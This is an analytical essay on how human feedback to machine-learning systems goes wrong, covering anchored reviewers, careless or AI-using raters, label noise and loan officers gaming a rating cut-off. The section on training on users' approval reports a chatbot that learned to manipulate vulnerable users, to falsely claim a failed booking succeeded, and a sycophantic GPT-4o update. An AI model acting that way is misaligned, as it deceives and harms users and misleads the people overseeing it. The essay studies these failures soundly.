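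Selecting cases this way misses confident errors, such as the white dogs labelled as cats. Concept drift creates more of them, because the model's confidence comes from what it learned earlier. For example, a fraud filter might correctly give small transfers between relatives a 1% risk until swindlers start to imitate them. If the bank's staff check the 100 transfers with estimated risks closest to 50% each week, they will never see the new fraud. Their labels will make the filter better at distinguishing cases that were already hard to classify.

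Random checks would find the fraud eventually. If it makes up 2% of all transfers, ten random checks a week have a $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$ chance of finding at least one case, so the average wait is about five and a half weeks. With fifty checks, the chance rises to 64% and the wait falls to about a week and a half. An operator can reserve part of the labelling budget for random checks and use the rest for uncertain cases.

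Sometimes the label doesn't exist, so asking more people doesn't help. A bank that rejects a loan applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the system's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees.

Feedback tends to correct forecasts that are too optimistic, but forecasts that are too pessimistic can last indefinitely. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with a predicted default risk above 10%. It predicts a 5% risk for one group of applicants whose true risk has risen to 15%, so it lends to them, sees the defaults and corrects the forecast. It predicts a 15% risk for another group whose true risk has fallen to 5%. The bank refuses them all, so it never sees the repayments that would correct its forecast.

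The bank could test the forecast by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. With 100 such loans, it should expect 15 defaults if the forecast is still right and 5 if the risk has fallen. If the true rate were 15%, five or fewer defaults would happen less than once in 500 tests, so 100 loans would be enough. Twenty would be too few, because one default or none would happen about 18% of the time even if the forecast were right. The test would cost the bank about 15 bad loans if the forecast was still right, but a hospital could not test its model by sending seriously ill people home at random.

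Skilled human decisions can make the missing labels more misleading. Suppose a loan officer meets 100 applicants with identical records and uses knowledge that isn't in those records to approve the 60 who seem most reliable. Three of the 60 default, or 5%. Ten of the 40 refused applicants would also have defaulted, so the true rate for this record is 13%. A model trained on the approved loans will estimate 5%, and adding more loans approved by the same officer would only narrow the margin of error around that wrong figure.

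### Seeing the system's answer first

Operators often collect labels by showing people the system's answer and asking them to correct it. People tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to establish trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

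| Radiologists | Rated correctly when suggestion was right | Rated correctly when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without a suggestion, and they may respond differently to a product they know from daily work.

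In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The workers caught 82% of the figures with spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

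Half the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the others did. Their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66%), because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Workers who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors than sceptics did. But it made no difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, which counts against the idea that a few early successes are enough to make reviewers less careful. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers also had no clear effect. The bonus was only £0.75, but the result fits Beck and colleagues' suggestion that many workers were already trying and found the task hard.

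A system can look more accurate than it is when its operator measures it against labels from reviewers who were anchored by its suggestions. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time, and reviewers accept all of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If the operator treats the reviewed labels as the truth, the measured accuracy is $80\% + 0.6 \times 20\% = 92\%$. Retraining on these labels also teaches the system to repeat many of its errors. Adding reviewers won't average out the errors if they all see the same suggestion.

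*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, where several answers could be reasonable. Suggestions from a language model did not make the annotators faster, but they did make them more confident, and the annotators adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. The model's measured performance was significantly higher when it was evaluated against those labels. To avoid this inflation, an operator needs some labels from people who have not seen the system's answer.

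Anchoring is harder to tell from real help when the suggestions point out problems. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), an AI judge flagged possible faults in AI-generated video advertisements. Reviewers accepted 75% of its findings about how products looked, although labels from people working without the judge supported only 46%. The reviewers may have deferred to the judge, but the people working without it may also have missed real faults. The study had only five reviewers.

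Assistance doesn't always have this effect. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking court filings in cases where the defendant had not responded. With an AI assistant that cited passages from the filings, reviewers worked 24% to 34% faster and made fewer errors. Generally, a smaller share of their positive findings were wrong, and there was no sign that they missed more of the true ones. Perhaps the citations helped by giving reviewers something specific to check.

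### Checking less over time

Reviewers may become less careful over time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent wrote faulty code that passed the automatic checks. The programmers had been warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

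Two other tasks had faults that made the checks fail. These visible failures seemed to make people more careful only briefly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, and overall detection was about the same before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%), so the size of this effect is uncertain.

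The programmers caught 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had fared. This suggests that reviewers benefit from feedback on their own work, though some of the improvement may have come from practice.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a longer-term decline in reviewers' scrutiny during real work. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code for public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and covered 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers probably weren't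 just becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think that reviewers became habituated and inspected less. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers would have less to criticise and would approve more. All the main agents received updates during the period. The study shows that reviewers commented less, but it had no measure of code quality, so it doesn't show that they missed more errors.

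Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, are ambiguous in the same way. New users let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Growing trust or improvements in the product could explain the trend.

Reviewers can reasonably check less as errors become rarer. If each check takes ten minutes and catches any error present, finding one error takes an average of 100 minutes when one answer in ten is wrong, and 1,000 minutes when one in a hundred is. But if conditions change and the error rate rises again, reviewers who have stopped checking will miss the new errors.

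The people giving feedback may also have lost some of the skill needed to notice errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI weakens the abilities needed to supervise it. The position paper draws on older research on automation and early studies of AI use, so it makes a reasonable case for the risk but doesn't measure how fast those abilities decline. They also warn of a feedback loop in which the results of poor oversight enter the data that developers use for further training.

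### Training on users' approval

Training can also move the system towards whatever people approve of. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme version of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

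In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful wish, such as using drugs, as they might tell a therapist. In one experiment, only 2% of users gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged the wish, and the rest preferred sensible advice. Each conversation came with a description of the user's character, and the descriptions of the 2% implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot encouraged these users' harmful wishes and gave the others appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

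A calculation shows why a small minority can have this effect. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, giving everyone sensible advice scores an average of $0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96$. Encouraging everyone scores −0.96. Encouraging only the 2% and giving everyone else sensible advice scores 1, the highest possible average. The majority's honest ratings therefore protect the minority only if the system can't tell the two groups apart.

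Users also approved of responses they could not easily check. In another setting, the chatbot's tool for booking tickets failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy setting, mixing in standard safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language.

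The models were small by current standards, and no real person took part. The simulation showed what training would do if some users rewarded harmful answers, but not how many real users reward them.

A milder case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

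OpenAI released the new version even though some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users' ratings, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, usage data, internal signals and user feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

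This account comes from the company itself, which calls its explanation an early assessment. The company reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, so it is unknown how much of the problem user ratings caused. The update made the model more agreeable in general, and nothing in the account suggests that the model had learned to single out vulnerable people.

Later research provides some of the evidence from real users that the simulation lacked. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study which found that sycophantic models validate users more often than humans judging the same situations do, and that users prefer and trust these models more than less sycophantic ones. They also cite an analysis of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which some users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality while the users rated the conversations favourably. These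 findings make it more plausible that real ratings reward harmful answers. As Mitchell and colleagues describe them, the findings don't show a deployed model learning to target a small minority, so that part of the 2024 result still rests on simulation.

### What honest feedback can and cannot correct

The people who gave GPT-4o a thumbs-up were presumably honest, and honest feedback also helped to expose the problem within days. A rating of one answer records whether a person liked it at that moment, but someone who has used the model for a weekend can notice that it agrees with everything and complain. Honest feedback can correct an error if people can notice it and the feedback channel lets them report it.

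The failed booking does not meet the first condition. A passenger who believes there is a ticket will honestly approve of the answer, but would rate it very differently at the airport. Waiting for that later rating would make the label more accurate, but also older and so more likely to be out of date when conditions are changing.

Time doesn't help if the person misperceives the outcome as well. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, analyse a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities, and learns from the results. An option truly succeeds with probability $\mu$. The user perceives a real success as a success with probability $u$, and a real failure as a success with probability $v$. The success rate that the user experiences is then

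$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

If $\mu = 0.6$, $u = 1$ and $v = 0.25$, the user experiences a success rate of 0.7. If the same distortion applies to every option, this user makes choices in the same pattern as an unbiased user whose options really have the higher success rates. An operator that sees only the choices can't tell the two users apart, no matter how much data it collects. In this example the bias preserves the order of the options, so the user can still learn which one is best, but the operator would overestimate how well that option works.

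Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, can do more damage. In the model, users with this bias may stick with a worse option forever, because they count each failure as a success. Biechy and colleagues prove that an operator can detect such a user by making the favoured option fail many times in a row, since only a biased user will keep choosing it. It remains unknown whether an operator could detect the bias from ordinary choices alone.

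The proof assumes an idealised user, and the test requires an operator to give people bad results on purpose. The test can also miss a fixed bias that doesn't depend on what the user believes. For example, a user who recognises every failure but overlooks some successes would abandon the option just as an unbiased user would. When the operator can observe the outcome directly, a simpler check is available. For the failed booking, it could look up whether the reservation exists before counting the passenger's thumbs-up.

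## Why do paid raters and employees supply careless or false feedback?

A paid rater could often spot an error by reading more closely, unlike a passenger who approves of a false booking confirmation and can't know that it is false. But closer reading takes effort and may bring the rater no benefit.

Suppose a contractor earns $2 for each pair of chatbot answers compared. Reading both answers and checking a few facts takes six minutes, so careful work pays $20 an hour. Skimming takes one minute and pays $120 an hour, as long as nobody notices. Hourly pay removes the reason to hurry, but the contractor can still save effort by reading less carefully. Economists call this problem moral hazard. It arises when one person pays for another's effort but cannot observe it, which gives the second person a reason to supply less.

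Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. If careful readers prefer the first answer with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{rater chooses the first answer}) = \eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}.$$

The operator wants to know $\eta$ but sees only the rater's choices. Comparing them with a manager's choices is of limited help, because careful people disagree too. If 73% of careful readers prefer the first answer, two of them will make the same choice only $0.73^2 + 0.27^2 \approx 61\%$ of the time. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair will match the manager 50% of the time. After 100 such pairs, a manager trying to tell a careful rater from a coin-tosser would still be wrong about one time in seven. A rater who tosses a coin for only a fifth of the pairs would match the manager 58% of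 the time, and the manager would need more than 2,000 pairs to distinguish that rater from a careful one equally reliably.

Real comparisons are often clearer than this one. Liu and colleagues used four sets of real preference data to calculate the fewest pairs any audit would have to check, even one that knew how the whole population would vote. For three of the sets, the minimum was between 100 and 500 pairs per rater. If a rater completes 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly audit would mean redoing 10 to 50 percent of the work. The fourth set needed far fewer checks because most of its preferences were clear.

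Testing the finished chatbot doesn't identify careless raters, because the operator trains it on everyone's answers together. For the same reason, raters never see their own careful work improve the chatbot.

### Contractors who had AI do the rating

Some raters have a chatbot do their work, which is harder to notice than random clicking because a chatbot's choices usually make sense. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, reports that contractors on OpenAI projects were fired for this. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors, who remained anonymous. Contractors on these projects rate and criticise ChatGPT's responses, including responses to real users, and some projects involve more than 10,000 people.

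Two of the three said that employers had dismissed people for using AI. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

One set of instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work forbids AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable. It also forbids reviewers to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Reviewers are told to look for signs such as repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work, and to judge the overall pattern of someone's work. They are also told not to explain to the person why they suspect AI, because that would make its use easier to hide.

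Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies people to train AI systems. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had been caught using AI to rate AI outputs.

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and said they either paid no attention and chose answers at random or purposely chose the worst one. The contractor doubted that this mattered much, with hundreds of other people rating too, but added that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

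There is good evidence that companies dismiss raters for using AI, because the documents, the contractors and Mercor's own statements agree. The accounts are much weaker evidence of how many raters use AI, because a contractor sees only part of a project and "tons" among thousands could be 1% or 20%. A count of dismissals wouldn't show this either, because it would miss raters who weren't caught and include any who were wrongly accused. Only one anonymous person reports sabotage, and Cox does not say that any of it happened on an OpenAI project.

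### How many crowd workers use AI

Estimates of AI use among online workers range from 1% to more than 80%, partly because studies count different things. The best-known early estimate comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper, then used a classifier to detect text from ChatGPT. It flagged between 33% and 46% of the summaries, depending on the confidence threshold. The study had only 46 summaries, and the researchers chose the task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. They warned that the result might not apply to other tasks.

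The newest evidence comes from direct records of AI use. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) analyzed the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and took part in studies on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. They matched these histories to 712,930 Prolific submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of the submissions, and the rate did not rise over time.

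Yet 68% of the workers had used AI at least once. Most did so rarely, and 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.4%. Workers did not use AI only for writing tasks, since about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions, almost exactly the rate for the others. Workers were paid for all 60 assisted submissions to studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

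The 1% figure could be too low, because the histories covered only ChatGPT, and about three quarters of donors also used another AI service more than once a month. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample regularly used ChatGPT.

Suspected AI use among paid participants can vary greatly by platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They flagged people who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using AI, which came to 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%). They could not confirm that the flagged answers came from a chatbot. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

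In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for software agents that complete entire surveys. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed at least one of their five best tests, compared with 41% of those recruited through Mechanical Turk. Of the people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed, so some of Prolific's 6% are probably false alarms. Another 2026 analysis, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, put the share of Mechanical Turk data completed by chatbots lower, at 16%.

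Asking people about their own AI use gives different numbers again. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used language models in some of their survey work. Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific workers directly, and only 11% said they had ever done so. Another 1,996 workers counted how many statements on a list were true of them, without saying which, which gave an estimate of 14%. About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT at least weekly. If they had behaved like the 408 donors, at least $0.63 \times 0.68 \approx 43\%$ should have said yes. The donors may have been unusual, and people may forget a single lapse years ago, but the difference suggests that many workers don't report their AI use.

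None of these workers was rating chatbot answers under contract to a company like Mercor. Contractors who do that work have longer assignments and can lose a steady income, whereas the Prolific workers risked almost nothing. The crowd-work studies are therefore a poor guide to how often workers on OpenAI's projects use AI, but they make it plausible that a small group is responsible for most of the AI use there too.

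### What careless and reversed answers do to training

When a contractor has a chatbot do the rating, the operator pays for a human rating but gets an AI one. The rating may be sensible, but it carries the chatbot's blind spots, and the operator doesn't know to allow for them.

Random answers are easier to analyse. Suppose 73% of careful readers prefer the first of two answers, which corresponds to a gap of 1 between their scores in the reward model. If raters answer half of the comparisons at random, the first answer wins

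$$0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 62\%$$

of the time, and the gap that best fits those votes is $\log(0.615/0.385) \approx 0.47$. If they answer every comparison carefully but deliberately reverse one in five, the first answer wins $0.8 \times 0.73 + 0.2 \times 0.27 \approx 64\%$ of the time, and the gap is about 0.57.

Stronger preferences lose more.

| Answers received | A 73% preference appears as | Inferred gap | A 95% preference appears as | Inferred gap |
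|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 73% | 1.0 | 95% | 3.0 |
| Half at random | 62% | 0.47 | 73% | 0.98 |
| One in five reversed | 64% | 0.57 | 77% | 1.22 |

If half of the raters' choices are random, a preference that nearly everyone shares looks like an ordinary 73% preference, and even a unanimous one appears as 75%. The reward model would still rank the answers correctly, but it would underestimate how much worse a terrible answer is than a mediocre one. The operator would also need roughly four times as many comparisons to establish which answer people prefer, because the random choices halve the majority's lead over 50%.

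Reversing an answer does twice as much damage as tossing a coin, since a coin toss still gives the careful reader's choice half the time. If raters reverse a share $r$ of their answers, the preference appears as

$$\frac{1}{2} + (1 - 2r)\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right),$$

so reversing 20% has the same effect as answering 40% at random. The contractor who picked the worst answers on purpose was probably right that one person makes little difference to the total. If one rater in 200 always reverses, 73% appears as 72.8%, although someone who targeted a narrow subject could do more. But every rater can reason in the same way, and the damage becomes substantial if a fifth of them act on it.

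Experiments broadly agree with these calculations. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on a public set of human comparisons, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in up to half of the pairs. The average gap between the two answers' scores shrank steadily as more pairs were swapped. Accuracy, or how often the model scored the preferred answer higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of pairs swapped, and one model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped. An operator who tracks only accuracy could easily miss moderate carelessness.

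With half of the pairs swapped, the comparisons contained no information about preferences, but the reward model trained on them still tended to give longer answers higher scores. The correlation between score and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on clean data. A reward model trained on worthless ratings could therefore push a chatbot towards long answers.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 84.3% with clean data to 75.7% when half of the labels were random and 53.2% when all of them were. Guessing would be expected to score 50%.

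The harm to the finished chatbot seems to be small at first, then to grow steeply as the share of wrong labels rises. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports tests in which researchers corrupted preference data for two tasks. Below 30% wrong labels, each extra ten percentage points lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the models with 45% of the labels wrong, but made them worse at 50%, when the preferences were random.

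That study found that three kinds of error did about equal harm at the same rate. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) contains evidence that the kind of error can matter. When researchers reversed 10% of the labels at random, a small model trained with direct preference optimisation fell from 63.3% to 62.3% accuracy. When the reversals depended on the answers' length, it fell to 51.7%. The size of that drop is doubtful, because accuracy was slightly higher with 20% reversed than with 10%, and two other training methods lost only about four points at 10%. Still, there is good reason to expect some difference. Random errors tend to cancel out, but if many tired raters simply choose the longer answer, or consult the same chatbot, the model can learn their shortcut.

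### Employees who may be training their replacement

A contractor who rates one pair in a million has almost no influence over what AI will be able to do. Futurism reports that one man who does this work told the Wall Street Journal that his quitting would not stop AI. But when only one employee knows how a job is really done, what they reveal could determine whether their employer still needs them.

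The nurse who flagged patients for the readmission model knew which of them had nobody at home to help. Suppose the hospital asks her to write down what she looks for so it can add this to the model. She thinks a full answer would raise her chance of losing her job from 10% to 20%, and that losing it would cost her $15,000. By her estimate, a full answer would cost her $1,500 on average, so a $200 bonus for taking part would not be enough to make up for the risk.

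Without lying, she can describe the patient's medicines and previous admissions but leave out the question about help at home. An operator can check a false rating against other people's ratings, but has nothing to compare when she leaves something out. The model's remaining error would look like chance variation among patients with the same record.

Organisational psychologists use the term "knowledge hiding" for deliberately concealing knowledge that a colleague has requested, and they usually measure it with questionnaires. Researchers might ask employees how much they fear being replaced by AI and how often they withhold information. If fearful employees report withholding more, fear may be the cause, but a bad relationship with management could also produce both answers, and a single questionnaire can't distinguish the two explanations. Researchers can also randomly assign people to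 read about a workplace where AI does or does not threaten jobs, then ask what they would do. This gives better evidence about cause, but it only measures what people say they would do in an imagined job.

People who withhold what they know have reason to hide this from a researcher too, particularly one their employer has invited. In a crowd-work study, Xu and Malkin promised 150 Prolific participants that admitting AI use would not affect their payment, yet all of them denied using it, including those whose copying and pasting had raised suspicion. A more convincing study of employees would give them cases with known exceptions, tell a random half that the system might replace staff, and count how many exceptions each group recorded.

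### Pay, dismissal and unclear rules

Raters' working conditions also affect whether careful work makes sense for them. In November 2025, Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reported that Mercor had abruptly ended a project for Meta that had more than 5,000 workers at its peak. Several said they had recently been told it would last until the end of the year. Mercor then offered them a similar project for less money. The company called the information "inaccurate". Futurism adds that Mercor's contractors must install time-tracking software.

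The threat of dismissal is weaker when contractors expect their work to end soon. Suppose a contractor earns $200 a week more than they could elsewhere, a shortcut saves them effort worth $100 a week, and they have a 5% chance each week of being caught and dismissed. If they expect the project to last another 26 weeks, dismissal would cost them $5,200, so the expected loss from a week of shortcuts is $260 and careful work is the better choice. If they expect it to end in four weeks, the expected loss is only $40, which is less than the shortcut saves them. An operator that cancels projects without warning leads its contractors to expect that their work will end soon.

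Workers also risk punishment for things they didn't do. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had seen answers they believed came from AI, and most of these judged by an AI-like writing style or unusually fast work. Seventeen rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment, so a worker who is wrongly suspected can go unpaid for honest work.

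Fast work may be a particularly poor sign of AI use. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. Sehgal and colleagues also found more AI use in submissions that took longer. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects also watch for fast work, and they are told not to explain their suspicions, which makes it harder for an innocent contractor to respond.

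A few rejections can keep a worker out of later studies, because many accept only workers with a high approval rate. Xu and Malkin required more than 98%, so a worker with two rejections in 100 submissions would not have qualified. But researchers on Prolific approved over 99% of submissions, so fear of arbitrary rejection is a weak explanation for AI use there. It is probably a better explanation where reviewers actively search for offenders.

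The evidence that low pay causes careless or false feedback is mixed. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was more common in submissions with higher rewards, even after adjusting for completion time, perhaps because better-paid tasks are harder. International Business Times Australia reports that some ChatGPT review assignments pay more than $50 an hour, which suggests that low pay is not the only problem. A contractor who shared a termination letter said they had felt "no joy in the work" and had needed "a little boost."

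*Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) describes a registered trial of how payments and performance bonuses affect AI use. The trial, due to end in December 2026, distinguishes between who takes part and how hard they work once they have joined. Higher pay could make people more careful, but it could also attract more people who run automated accounts, so the answers could get better or worse overall.

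## What happens when the person giving feedback gains from the system's answer?

A loan officer who earns a bonus for every loan has a stake in what the bank's software decides, unlike a contractor who rates chatbot answers at random. The officer's errors when giving it feedback will mostly favour approval, and so will those of colleagues on the same bonus.

Suppose the software rejects one of the officer's customers. The officer could report a debt of €10,000 when the customer owes €20,000, or could change one entry after another until the software approves the loan. If the customer has mentioned that her employer is about to close and the form has no field for that, the officer could also say nothing about it.

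The officer can also mislead the bank through selective reporting, using only true statements. Suppose typing slips overstate customers' debts as often as they understate them, and the officer rechecks the figures only after a rejection. Every correction is accurate, but the slips in customers' favor remain in the records, so the bank's data will make its borrowers look safer than they are.

### Loan officers and the rating cut-off

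In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Loan officers entered each customer's details, including income, costs, assets and liabilities. The software combined these with an outside credit score, personal data such as age, and any history with the bank to produce a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). It automatically rejected every application rated worse than a cut-off. Officers could not override a rejection or add their own impressions, but they could change an entry and ask for a new rating.

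Officers received a fixed salary and a bonus of up to 25% of it. The bonus depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. A better rating raised the fee for a loan slightly, but the average fee was about 20 times the gain from one extra notch, so getting the application past the cut-off mattered most. The bank also ranked its officers against each other at least once a week. But it later checked a random sample of the paperwork, so an officer who entered false figures took some risk.

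The bank's official records kept only the last attempt at each application. One risk-management system saved every attempt, and officers generally did not know this. It held 442,255 attempts, or 1.83 per application. The researchers give this example from 4 May 2009, when a customer wanted to borrow €4,000 and the cut-off was 11:

| Time | Liabilities entered | Monthly income entered | Rating | Result |
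|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €23,000 | €1,900 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:14 pm | €23,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:15 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Officer rejects |
| 4:15 pm | €19,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:16 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Loan accepted |

The officer apparently corrected the debt to €19,000, saw the application fail, and changed it back to €10,000. The official record would have shown only the last entry, which looks like any other application.

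Most repeated attempts are less blatant, and an officer may have good reasons to recheck a rejected application. A change in the cut-off helped to show that incentives also played a part. On 1 January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but kept officers' sales targets the same. Applications first rated 12 averaged 1.93 attempts when that rating passed and 2.76 after it became a fail. Applications first rated 15 failed under both rules, but they were now further from the cut-off, and their average fell from 3.23 to 2.73. About 16% of the applications that failed at first had passed by the last attempt. The improvement came from the financial entries that officers controlled, while the outside credit score hardly changed.

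Defaults provide the best evidence that many of the changes were false. If officers were only correcting mistakes, two loans with the same final rating should be equally risky, however many attempts each one took. Berg and colleagues compared the shares of loans that defaulted within a year:

| Period and final rating | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, rating 12 | 5.2% | 5.7% |
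| 2008, rating 14 (the cut-off) | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| 2009–10, rating 9 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 2009–10, rating 11 (the cut-off) | 7.8% | 10.1% |

Loans that took more attempts were clearly riskier only at the cut-off, where an officer had the most to gain from changing the figures. Defaults were also more common when the attempts came in quick succession. The first rating helped predict defaults, but the change between the first and last ratings did not, so the new entries seem to have added little information.

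Customers whose reported debts and costs fell between the first and last attempts defaulted more often, but those whose reported income or assets rose did not. Officers would have needed documents to support extra income, but they could understate a customer's debts by leaving one out. Some of the false reports may therefore have been omissions.

The researchers never saw what customers actually owed, so they could not count the false entries. Their comparison may understate the difference in risk, because an officer who needed only one false change made two attempts, which puts the loan in the group with fewer defaults. Across all loans, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts, from one to 2.63, was associated with a rise of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in a default rate of 2.49%. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and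 Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, concludes that manipulation was widespread among officers and reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Low-performing officers manipulated more towards the end of the year.

### Repeated attempts and silence

Repeated attempts can succeed even if the supplier changes nothing, provided that the system's answers vary at random. Suppose an AI system that checks expense claims wrongly approves a certain invalid claim 10% of the time. Someone who submits it $k$ times has a

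$$1 - 0.9^k$$

chance of at least one approval, which is 41% for five attempts and 65% for ten. If the employer keeps only the final decision, it can't tell a claim that passed at once from one that failed nine times.

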